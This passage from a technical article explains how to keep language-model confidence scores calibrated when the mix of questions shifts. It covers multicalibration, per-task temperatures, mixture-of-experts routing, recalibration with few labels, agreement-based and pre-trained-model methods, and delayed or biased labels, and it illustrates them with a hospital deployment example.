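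Multicalibration had a lower error than global calibration in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. On PKU, a set of 73,900 comparisons about safety, its worst error in groups defined by relative length was 5.6%, compared with 19.2% for the best alternative designed to remove judge biases. Naming the length groups roughly halved that error. The judge's accuracy on PKU also rose from 63% to 69%, because the corrections moved some confidences across 0.5.

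These results are encouraging for groups that nobody specified in advance. But the study used cross-validation, in which calibration and test examples come from the same dataset, so it did not test a changed mix of inputs. It also predicted human preferences rather than whether a free-form answer was correct.

### One temperature for many tasks

A less demanding precaution is to fit one temperature on labelled answers pooled from many domains. This can stop any single domain from dominating the fit, though it doesn't make the calibrator correct in each domain. In the easy and hard example, fitting on equal numbers of each kind would lower a score of 0.8 to 0.7. The error would then be at most 20 points under any mix of the two, compared with 30 points for the calibrator that outputs 0.8.

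In Afrin and Shihab's tests on language-model judges, a temperature fitted on seven domains together gave a slightly better average Brier score in the eighth than a temperature fitted on a single domain. But the 95% intervals for the two improvements overlap almost entirely (0.090 to 0.245 and 0.081 to 0.231), and the pooled fit used seven times as many labels. Pooling has at most a small advantage here, whereas training probes on several datasets sometimes improved ranking greatly.

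If tasks need very different temperatures, as Shen found for Qwen2.5-7B, using one for all of them is a poor compromise. *Thermometer* (2024) instead trains a small model to predict a suitable temperature for a new task from unlabelled examples. Each training step picks one of the labelled tasks at random, draws a batch of examples from it and updates the model to reduce the calibration loss. Every task is equally likely to be picked, so large datasets don't dominate training.

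Thermometer predicts the temperature from features that the language model computes from its input, so it can respond to changes that don't appear in the confidence scores. If hard questions have recognisable features, Thermometer could choose a higher temperature for a task full of them, even if the scores look the same. This only works if the relation between features and the best temperature is the same in the new task as in the training tasks, which cannot be confirmed from unlabelled data. Because Thermometer uses a single temperature per task, it also gives easy and hard questions with the same score within that task the same probability.

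### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model combines several predictors, called experts, using a router that sets how much each one contributes. Hard routing sends each input to a single expert, while soft routing outputs a weighted average of several experts' probabilities. If every expert is calibrated on the inputs it handles, it seems that the whole model should stay calibrated when the mix of inputs changes.

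In a mixture-of-experts model with hard routing, the inputs sent to each expert form a group, and the groups don't overlap. Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026) prove in *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* that if each expert is calibrated on its own group, the model stays calibrated when the router changes how often it uses each expert, provided that accuracy at each expert's confidence levels stays the same.

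With soft routing, calibrated experts are not enough. Suppose two experts, A and B, both always output 0.7, and the router splits its weight between them differently for each of three equally common kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Weight on A | Weight on B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug names | 0.25 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Doses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Side effects | 0.75 | 0.25 | 80% |

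If each question counts in proportion to the weight A receives on it, accuracy is (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.8)/1.5 = 70%, so A is calibrated on its share of the data. B is too, by symmetry. The combined model always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. If staff start asking only about doses, it still reports 0.7 but is right half the time.

Wong and colleagues prove that a soft-routed model stays calibrated under every change in the mix of routing weights and expert outputs only if it is calibrated on each combination of them. They therefore train the whole model with more weight on high-loss examples, which are likely to include the miscalibrated combinations that a shift could make more common. In their experiments on images and text, this improved the trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

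The result also applies to local calibrators, which use hard routing when they give each answer the curve of one cluster. Averaging the curves of several nearby clusters, which may look smoother, is soft routing, so calibrating each curve separately no longer guarantees that the final probability is calibrated.

### Rare groups, new groups and changes within a group

Calibrating on more groups leaves fewer labels for each. With 16 topics and five confidence levels, 400 labelled answers give an average of five per combination, too few to estimate accuracy reliably. Local Platt scaling avoids this by requiring at least 50 examples in a cluster, but a rare kind of question may never get its own curve. Small datasets are also a problem for multicalibration. In the study of judges, the worst error related to answer position was 13.4% on a set of 709 comparisons, compared with 2.8% on PKU.

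The tolerance in the multicalibration algorithm can also leave errors in rare groups uncorrected. In the earlier example of a group that makes up 1% of answers and is 40 points less accurate than the rest, the product is about 0.0016, so with a tolerance of 0.01 the algorithm would stop without correcting the group's error. The hospital could reduce this risk by labelling more answers from rare groups and setting a separate tolerance for each.

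Multicalibration guarantees nothing for a group with no calibration examples. If the hospital opens a children's ward and the calibration set contains only questions about adults, local Platt scaling will apply the nearest neighbour's curve to a question about a child's dose, however far away that neighbour is. The software would need a separate limit on distance to detect that the question is new.

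The mix of questions within a group from the calibration set can also change. Suppose that half of the hard questions in the calibration set concern doses, with 30% accuracy, and the rest concern side effects, with 70% accuracy. Reporting a confidence of 0.5 for all hard questions is correct on average, but 20 points too high if staff ask only about doses. Splitting the group by topic would fix this particular problem but leave fewer labels in each part.

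Groups defined by inputs alone don't protect against conditional shift either, where the correct answer to the same question changes, as when a new treatment guideline makes old answers wrong. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such changes by defining groups by inputs and labels together. To use this before launch, the hospital would have to anticipate how the correct answers to its questions might change.

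## Recalibrating with data from deployment

After launch, the hospital can collect the deployment data it lacked before. A pharmacist can grade some answers, and the software logs thousands of ungraded ones. Fitting a calibrator on graded deployment answers requires no assumption about how the questions or answers changed, so it works under conditional shift as well as covariate shift. Ungraded answers take almost no effort to collect, but they help only if some observable feature of them correlates with correctness.

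### What 16 or 100 labels achieve

In Afrin and Shihab's tests on language-model judges, fitting a temperature on 16 graded answers from the new domain worsened the Brier score in a smaller share of transfers than any other method.

| Labels used for fitting | Temperature: Brier | Temperature: harm rate | Platt: Brier | Platt: harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 from another domain | 0.267 | 0.13 | 0.362 | 0.34 |
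| 16 from the new domain | 0.243 | 0.09 | 0.278 | 0.12 |

Platt scaling gained most from the new labels because it was no longer fitted to another domain's accuracy. The harm rates of 0.09 and 0.12 are too close to rank the two methods, since their 95% intervals are 0 to 0.24 and 0 to 0.31. The temperature result is also modest in absolute terms, because always reporting a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

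The labels helped better judges more. With 16 labels from the new domain, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score of the four newer judges from 0.299 to 0.181, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.232 to 0.180. Platt scaling with labels from another domain had made both scores worse.

About 100 labels can help much more if the score already ranks answers well. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read a question and another model's answer and output the probability that the answer is correct. The training data were 32,419 answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They applied it to models and domains absent from training, and fitted calibrators on about 100 graded answers from each. The table gives the ECE.

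| What was new | No recalibration | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the answers (four models) | 0.259 | 0.076 | 0.058 |
| The domain of the questions (four groups) | 0.271 | 0.050 | 0.080 |

For the four new models, the AUROC was still about 0.81, so the ranking was good and only the probabilities were wrong. Ranking was worse in new domains, and recalibration did not restore it. Hayes and colleagues therefore advise grading a sample first, recalibrating if only the probabilities are off, and fine-tuning the estimator if the ranking is worse too.

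### One parameter or two

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* calls one-parameter calibrators typically unnecessary because Platt scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case. With few labels, however, Platt scaling's extra parameter lets it fit chance variation in the sample.

If a model gives 90% confidence for every answer, Platt scaling replaces that figure with the accuracy on the graded sample. Temperature scaling does the same if that accuracy is above 50%, and otherwise gives 50%. The table shows the root-mean-square error of each method's confidence relative to the true accuracy, in percentage points.

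| True accuracy | Labels | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 9 | 13 |
| 50% | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| 30% | 16 | 20 | 11 |
| 30% | 100 | 20 | 5 |

The floor at one half limits temperature scaling's error from unrepresentative samples when accuracy is near one half, but it causes a large error when accuracy is far below that. When accuracy is well above one half, the two methods give nearly the same result here. If the scores vary, Platt scaling must also estimate a slope, which adds sampling error. Temperature scaling is therefore safer with 16 labels unless most of the graded answers are wrong, while 100 labels are usually enough for Platt scaling.

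Both methods can give misleading results when the sample is very small. If 90% of answers are correct, a sample of 16 contains no errors about 19% of the time, and both calibrators would then output probabilities near 100%. Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the sample would limit the probability to about 94% in this example.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured how many labels different calibrators need. They used Laya, a model that picks from a list of options, and fitted a separate calibrator for each combination of question type and number of options. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE across these groups from 0.143 to 0.089 with ten labels per group. Platt scaling needed about 20 to reach a similar level and isotonic regression about 80, but with 320 labels Platt scaling had the lowest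 error. Laya's temperature acts on all the options at once, so it can lower confidence below one half. Temperature scaling can't do that to a single score that starts above one half, so for free-form answers with one score each, Platt scaling could become the better choice with fewer labels.

Using a single temperature for all of Laya's questions raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. The model was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 11 or more options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five, so the two groups needed opposite corrections. A hospital with 100 labels might therefore do better by fitting one temperature to each of a few groups than by fitting one flexible curve to everything.

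If the hospital only needs to limit errors, it can set a confidence cutoff for each group and skip recalibration. Khan and Misri aimed for a 10% error rate among answered questions. Laya answered 6.9% of questions with a single cutoff on its original confidences, and 46.3% after recalibration by group. With a separate cutoff for each group, it answered 45.4% without recalibration.

### Which answers to grade

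The simplest unbiased sample is a random one, but it may contain few answers in the range that matters for a decision. The hospital can grade more answers near its threshold without distorting the accuracy there. If the choice of which answers to grade depends only on the score and chance, then

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,\ \text{graded})=P(Y=1\mid S=s).$$

The choice can still distort a rigid calibrator, because its curve fits best where the labels are concentrated. To correct this, the hospital can weight each graded answer by one over its probability πᵢ of being chosen. Write Aᵢ = 1 if answer i is graded and 0 otherwise, and ℓᵢ for its loss. Then

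$$E\Big[\sum_i \frac{A_i}{\pi_i}\,\ell_i\Big]=\sum_i \ell_i,$$

so on average the weighted loss equals the loss from grading everything. Suppose 8,000 answers score above 0.8 and 2,000 score below, and the pharmacist grades 50 from each group at random. Each high-scoring answer then gets a weight of 160 and each low-scoring one a weight of 40. Unlike the density ratios in reweighting, these weights are known exactly, because the hospital chose the probabilities itself. The same method works if it grades extra answers from a rare topic.

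The formula fails if some answers can never be chosen for checking, or if people choose them for unrecorded reasons. A pharmacist who picks answers that look suspicious will find more errors than in a random sample, even among answers with the same score.

A more targeted strategy is to label the answers where calibration seems worst. *Label with Confidence* does this for language models that classify data and reports a calibration error 46% below that of uncalibrated scores. That reduction includes the benefit of calibrating at all, so it doesn't show how much better the strategy is than random sampling.

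### Combining old data with new

Combining the plentiful but possibly misleading old labels with the few relevant new ones can give a more accurate estimate than using either alone. Suppose the old calibrator gives 80% at some score but the true accuracy in deployment is 60%, an error of 20 points. An estimate from 16 new labels is typically off by 12 points. A weighted average of the two, with 73% of the weight on the new estimate, is typically off by about 10. The best weight depends on how far the old value is from the truth, which the hospital can only estimate roughly from the new labels.

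*BUDDY* describes a method for language models that combines a large dataset with a small sample from deployment. It assumes that both involve the same task and overlap to some degree, and it has three stages:

1. Fit an ensemble of calibrators on the large dataset.
2. Fit a temperature for each group of inputs, to correct errors that a whole group shares.
3. Adjust the result to deployment by minimising a loss with more weight on examples that resemble deployment data.

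A classifier trained to distinguish the two datasets supplies the weights in the third stage, as in ordinary reweighting. The loss is also "tilted", which usually means replacing the weighted average of the losses with

$$L_t=\frac1t\log\Big(\sum_i w_i\,e^{t\ell_i}\Big),$$

where the weights add up to 1. As t approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary weighted average. A positive t makes large losses count for more, and a negative t makes them count for less. With equal weights, losses of 0.1 and 0.5 average 0.30, but at t = 5 the tilted value is 0.39.

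*BUDDY* reports consistently better calibration than its baselines on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, using few deployment examples. Its theoretical guarantees cover the estimates of the group temperatures and the calibration error that remains within groups. The method uses the weights only for a final adjustment, so errors in them may do less harm than if the whole fit depended on them. But if the calibration and deployment data barely overlap, this adjustment has few relevant calibration examples to emphasise.

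### Agreement between two answers

Without any labels, the hospital can still check how often the model gives the same answer twice. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use this to calibrate a score in their method, BASC:

1. For each of many unlabelled prompts, generate an answer and compute its score S.
2. Generate a second answer independently. Set B = 1 if the two agree and B = 0 if not.
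3. Fit isotonic regression to the pairs of S and B.

In deployment, the software generates one answer and applies the fitted curve to its score.

Let κ(X) be the self-consistency of the first answer, meaning the chance that an independent second answer agrees with it. For a given prompt and first answer, B is 1 with probability κ(X). Averaging over all inputs with the same score gives

$$E[B\mid X]=\kappa(X),\qquad\text{so}\qquad E[B\mid S=s]=E[\kappa(X)\mid S=s].$$

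A single comparison gives little information about one prompt, but averaging comparisons over many prompts gives an unbiased estimate of their average self-consistency. Isotonic regression therefore learns to predict self-consistency without a measurement of it for any single prompt.

Generating two answers for each of many prompts is also more efficient than generating many answers for each of a few prompts. Suppose that, among prompts with the same score, half have a self-consistency of 0.9 and half have 0.5. With 200 generated answers, the hospital could use two for each of 100 prompts or 20 for each of ten. The standard error of the estimated average self-consistency is 4.6 percentage points with 100 prompts and 7.0 with ten, because ten prompts may not be representative.

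The hospital wants the probability of being correct, however, which can differ from self-consistency. Among answers reported at p, the error splits into two parts:

$$P(Y=1\mid g(S)=p)-p=\big(E[\kappa\mid g(S)=p]-p\big)+E[Y-\kappa\mid g(S)=p].$$

Zollo and colleagues use the bound by Rossellini and colleagues described earlier to prove that more unlabelled prompts shrink the first part. The second part remains no matter how many prompts the hospital uses. If the model's answers to some kind of question agree with each other 90% of the time but are right 60% of the time, a confidence score that perfectly matches the agreement rate is 30 points too high.

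Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on two mathematics datasets, and six of them on three datasets of factual and science questions. One version of BASC calibrates the token probability directly. The other trains a probe on the model's hidden states to predict agreement, then calibrates the probe's output. The table gives the ECE when the calibration prompts came from different languages or datasets than the test prompts.

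| | Other languages | Other mathematics set | Other question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncalibrated | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| BASC with a learned score | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 samples in deployment | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The learned score did best of the three methods that need only one answer in deployment. On mathematics, BASC worsened the calibration of the token probability, probably because token probability was related to agreement differently in the two sets.

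BASC needs no labels, so the hospital can avoid this problem by using prompts from deployment. The guarantee assumes that the calibration prompts come from the same distribution as later ones. When they did, the ECE of BASC on token probabilities was 0.045 on mathematics and 0.094 on the other questions, compared with 0.140 and 0.180 in the table. Fitting the same kind of two-stage calibrator on correctness labels lowered the ECE further, to 0.038 and 0.064, with the larger improvement outside mathematics.

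A low ECE again accompanies a loss of information. Averaged over all tests without shift, BASC on token probabilities had a lower ECE than agreement with 100 samples (0.069 against 0.090) but a worse Brier score (0.167 against 0.125).

The gap between agreement and correctness also varies with the type of question. For five Qwen3 models, a version of ECE that emphasises large gaps was 0.037 for self-consistency on GSM8K (mathematics word problems) and 0.204 on WebQuestions (factual questions). If users switch from mathematics problems to factual questions, refitting on agreement corrects the scores but leaves the larger gap between agreement and correctness, which grading a few answers would reveal.

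### Borrowing confidence from the pre-trained model

Language models learn to predict text in pre-training, and later training teaches them to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The later training often makes them overconfident, while the pre-trained versions tend to be better calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pre-trained model's confidence in place of labels to recalibrate the final model.

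One way to set the temperature is to bring the final model's probabilities as close as possible to the pre-trained model's on unlabelled questions, but this fails when the two models' most likely answers differ. Suppose there are two options, and the final model gives A a probability of 0.9 while the pre-trained model gives it 0.3. Temperature scaling can lower 0.9 only as far as 0.5, so the closest match needs an infinite temperature. Many such questions push the fitted temperature far too high and make the final model underconfident. The pre-trained model's 0.3 is also a poor target, since the final model may have learned from later training that A is right.

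Their method, DACA, therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models prefer the same answer. On 57 subjects from MMLU, it lowered the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling with the small labelled sets available for each subject lowered it to 9.7%. The pre-trained model can also come from another developer, as when DACA used Gemma-3-12B to lower GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

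For open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues had the final model write an answer and then asked both models whether it was correct. They fitted the temperature on cases where both preferred "yes" or both preferred "no". On TruthfulQA, this lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 31.0% to 5.2%. The method relies on the same temperature also suiting questions where the models disagree. Those questions may well be harder, and if they become more common in deployment, the temperature could be too low.

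Zollo and colleagues found that the pre-trained model's confidence was unreliable for reasoning models. They used the pre-trained versions of five Qwen3 models to compute the probability of answers written by the final versions. With the reasoning included, the average AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.43 for each model, so more probable answers were less likely to be correct. Agreement with 100 samples had an AUROC of at least 0.80. They suggest that long reasoning is too unlike the pre-trained model's usual text for that model's probabilities to reflect correctness.

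This finding does not directly refute DACA, which fits a temperature only where the models agree and uses a yes/no question for free-form answers. But DACA's good result on open-ended questions comes from one question set and from models that answer without long reasoning. For a current reasoning model, the evidence better supports using agreement between answers as a substitute for labels.

### When to refit

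A new model, prompt, sampling temperature or grader can suddenly change the scores or labels, so the hospital should recalibrate on newly graded answers to old questions before deploying it.

The mix of questions usually changes more gradually, and the hospital must decide how many weeks of labels to use. Suppose accuracy at a given score is about 60% and falls by one point a week, and the pharmacist grades ten random answers at that score each week. An average over the last four weeks is typically off by 7.9 points, mostly because it uses only 40 labels. The error is 6.5 points over eight weeks. Over 26 weeks it is 12.9 points, mostly because the old labels are out of date. If accuracy changes faster, the hospital needs a shorter window or more labels.

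Refitting the calibrator after every small fluctuation would add noise to the probabilities. The hospital can keep some graded answers out of the fit and replace the old calibrator only if the new one has a lower Brier score on them. If it has too few graded answers to hold many out, it can use cross-validation, fitting on most of them, testing on the rest, and repeating until each answer has been used for testing.

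### Labels that arrive late

Staff discover some errors only weeks later, for example when a patient returns. If the hospital counts every answer without a reported error as correct, recent answers appear more accurate than they are. Suppose 60% of answers with a given confidence score are correct and staff have so far reported 30% of the errors. The recorded accuracy is then 60% plus 0.7 × 40%, or 88%.

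If the hospital knows from past cases what share α of errors is still unreported at a given age, it can correct the recorded accuracy:

$$\text{true accuracy}=\frac{\text{recorded accuracy}-\alpha}{1-\alpha}=\frac{0.88-0.7}{0.3}=0.6.$$

The correction also magnifies chance variation, raising the standard error with 100 answers from 3 points to 11. Waiting until most errors have been found avoids this, but the calibrator then reflects an older mix of questions. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) builds corrections for missing clean labels into the loss used to fit temperature or Platt scaling.

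### Labels for only some answers

User reports are a poor sample even when they arrive immediately. Suppose 60% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct, and users report half of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones. Only 13% of the reported answers are correct, so a calibrator fitted on reports alone would set confidence 47 percentage points too low at that score.

Reviewing the least confident answers first finds errors efficiently, but it leaves most scores without labels. On a set of medical and scientific questions, Hayes and colleagues found that nearly all of the first 25 answers reviewed this way were wrong, although 55% of all answers were correct. Platt scaling fitted only on those 25 could assign every answer a probability near zero.

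When people review only low-scoring answers, a small random audit of the other answers can supply the missing labels. Suppose a pharmacist reviews all 2,000 low-scoring answers and a random 5% of the 8,000 that the software shows directly. The audit adds 400 labels. Low-scoring answers then make up 83% of the labels but only 20% of all answers, so each audit label gets a weight of 20 to correct the imbalance.

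The opposite problem arises if the software withholds low-scoring answers and no one reviews them. Suppose the hospital updates its model and the new one answers dosing questions much better, but the old calibrator still gives those answers a low probability of being correct. The software keeps withholding them, so no one labels them, and refitting the calibrator can't correct the probability. Sending a small random sample of the withheld answers to a pharmacist would supply the missing labels.
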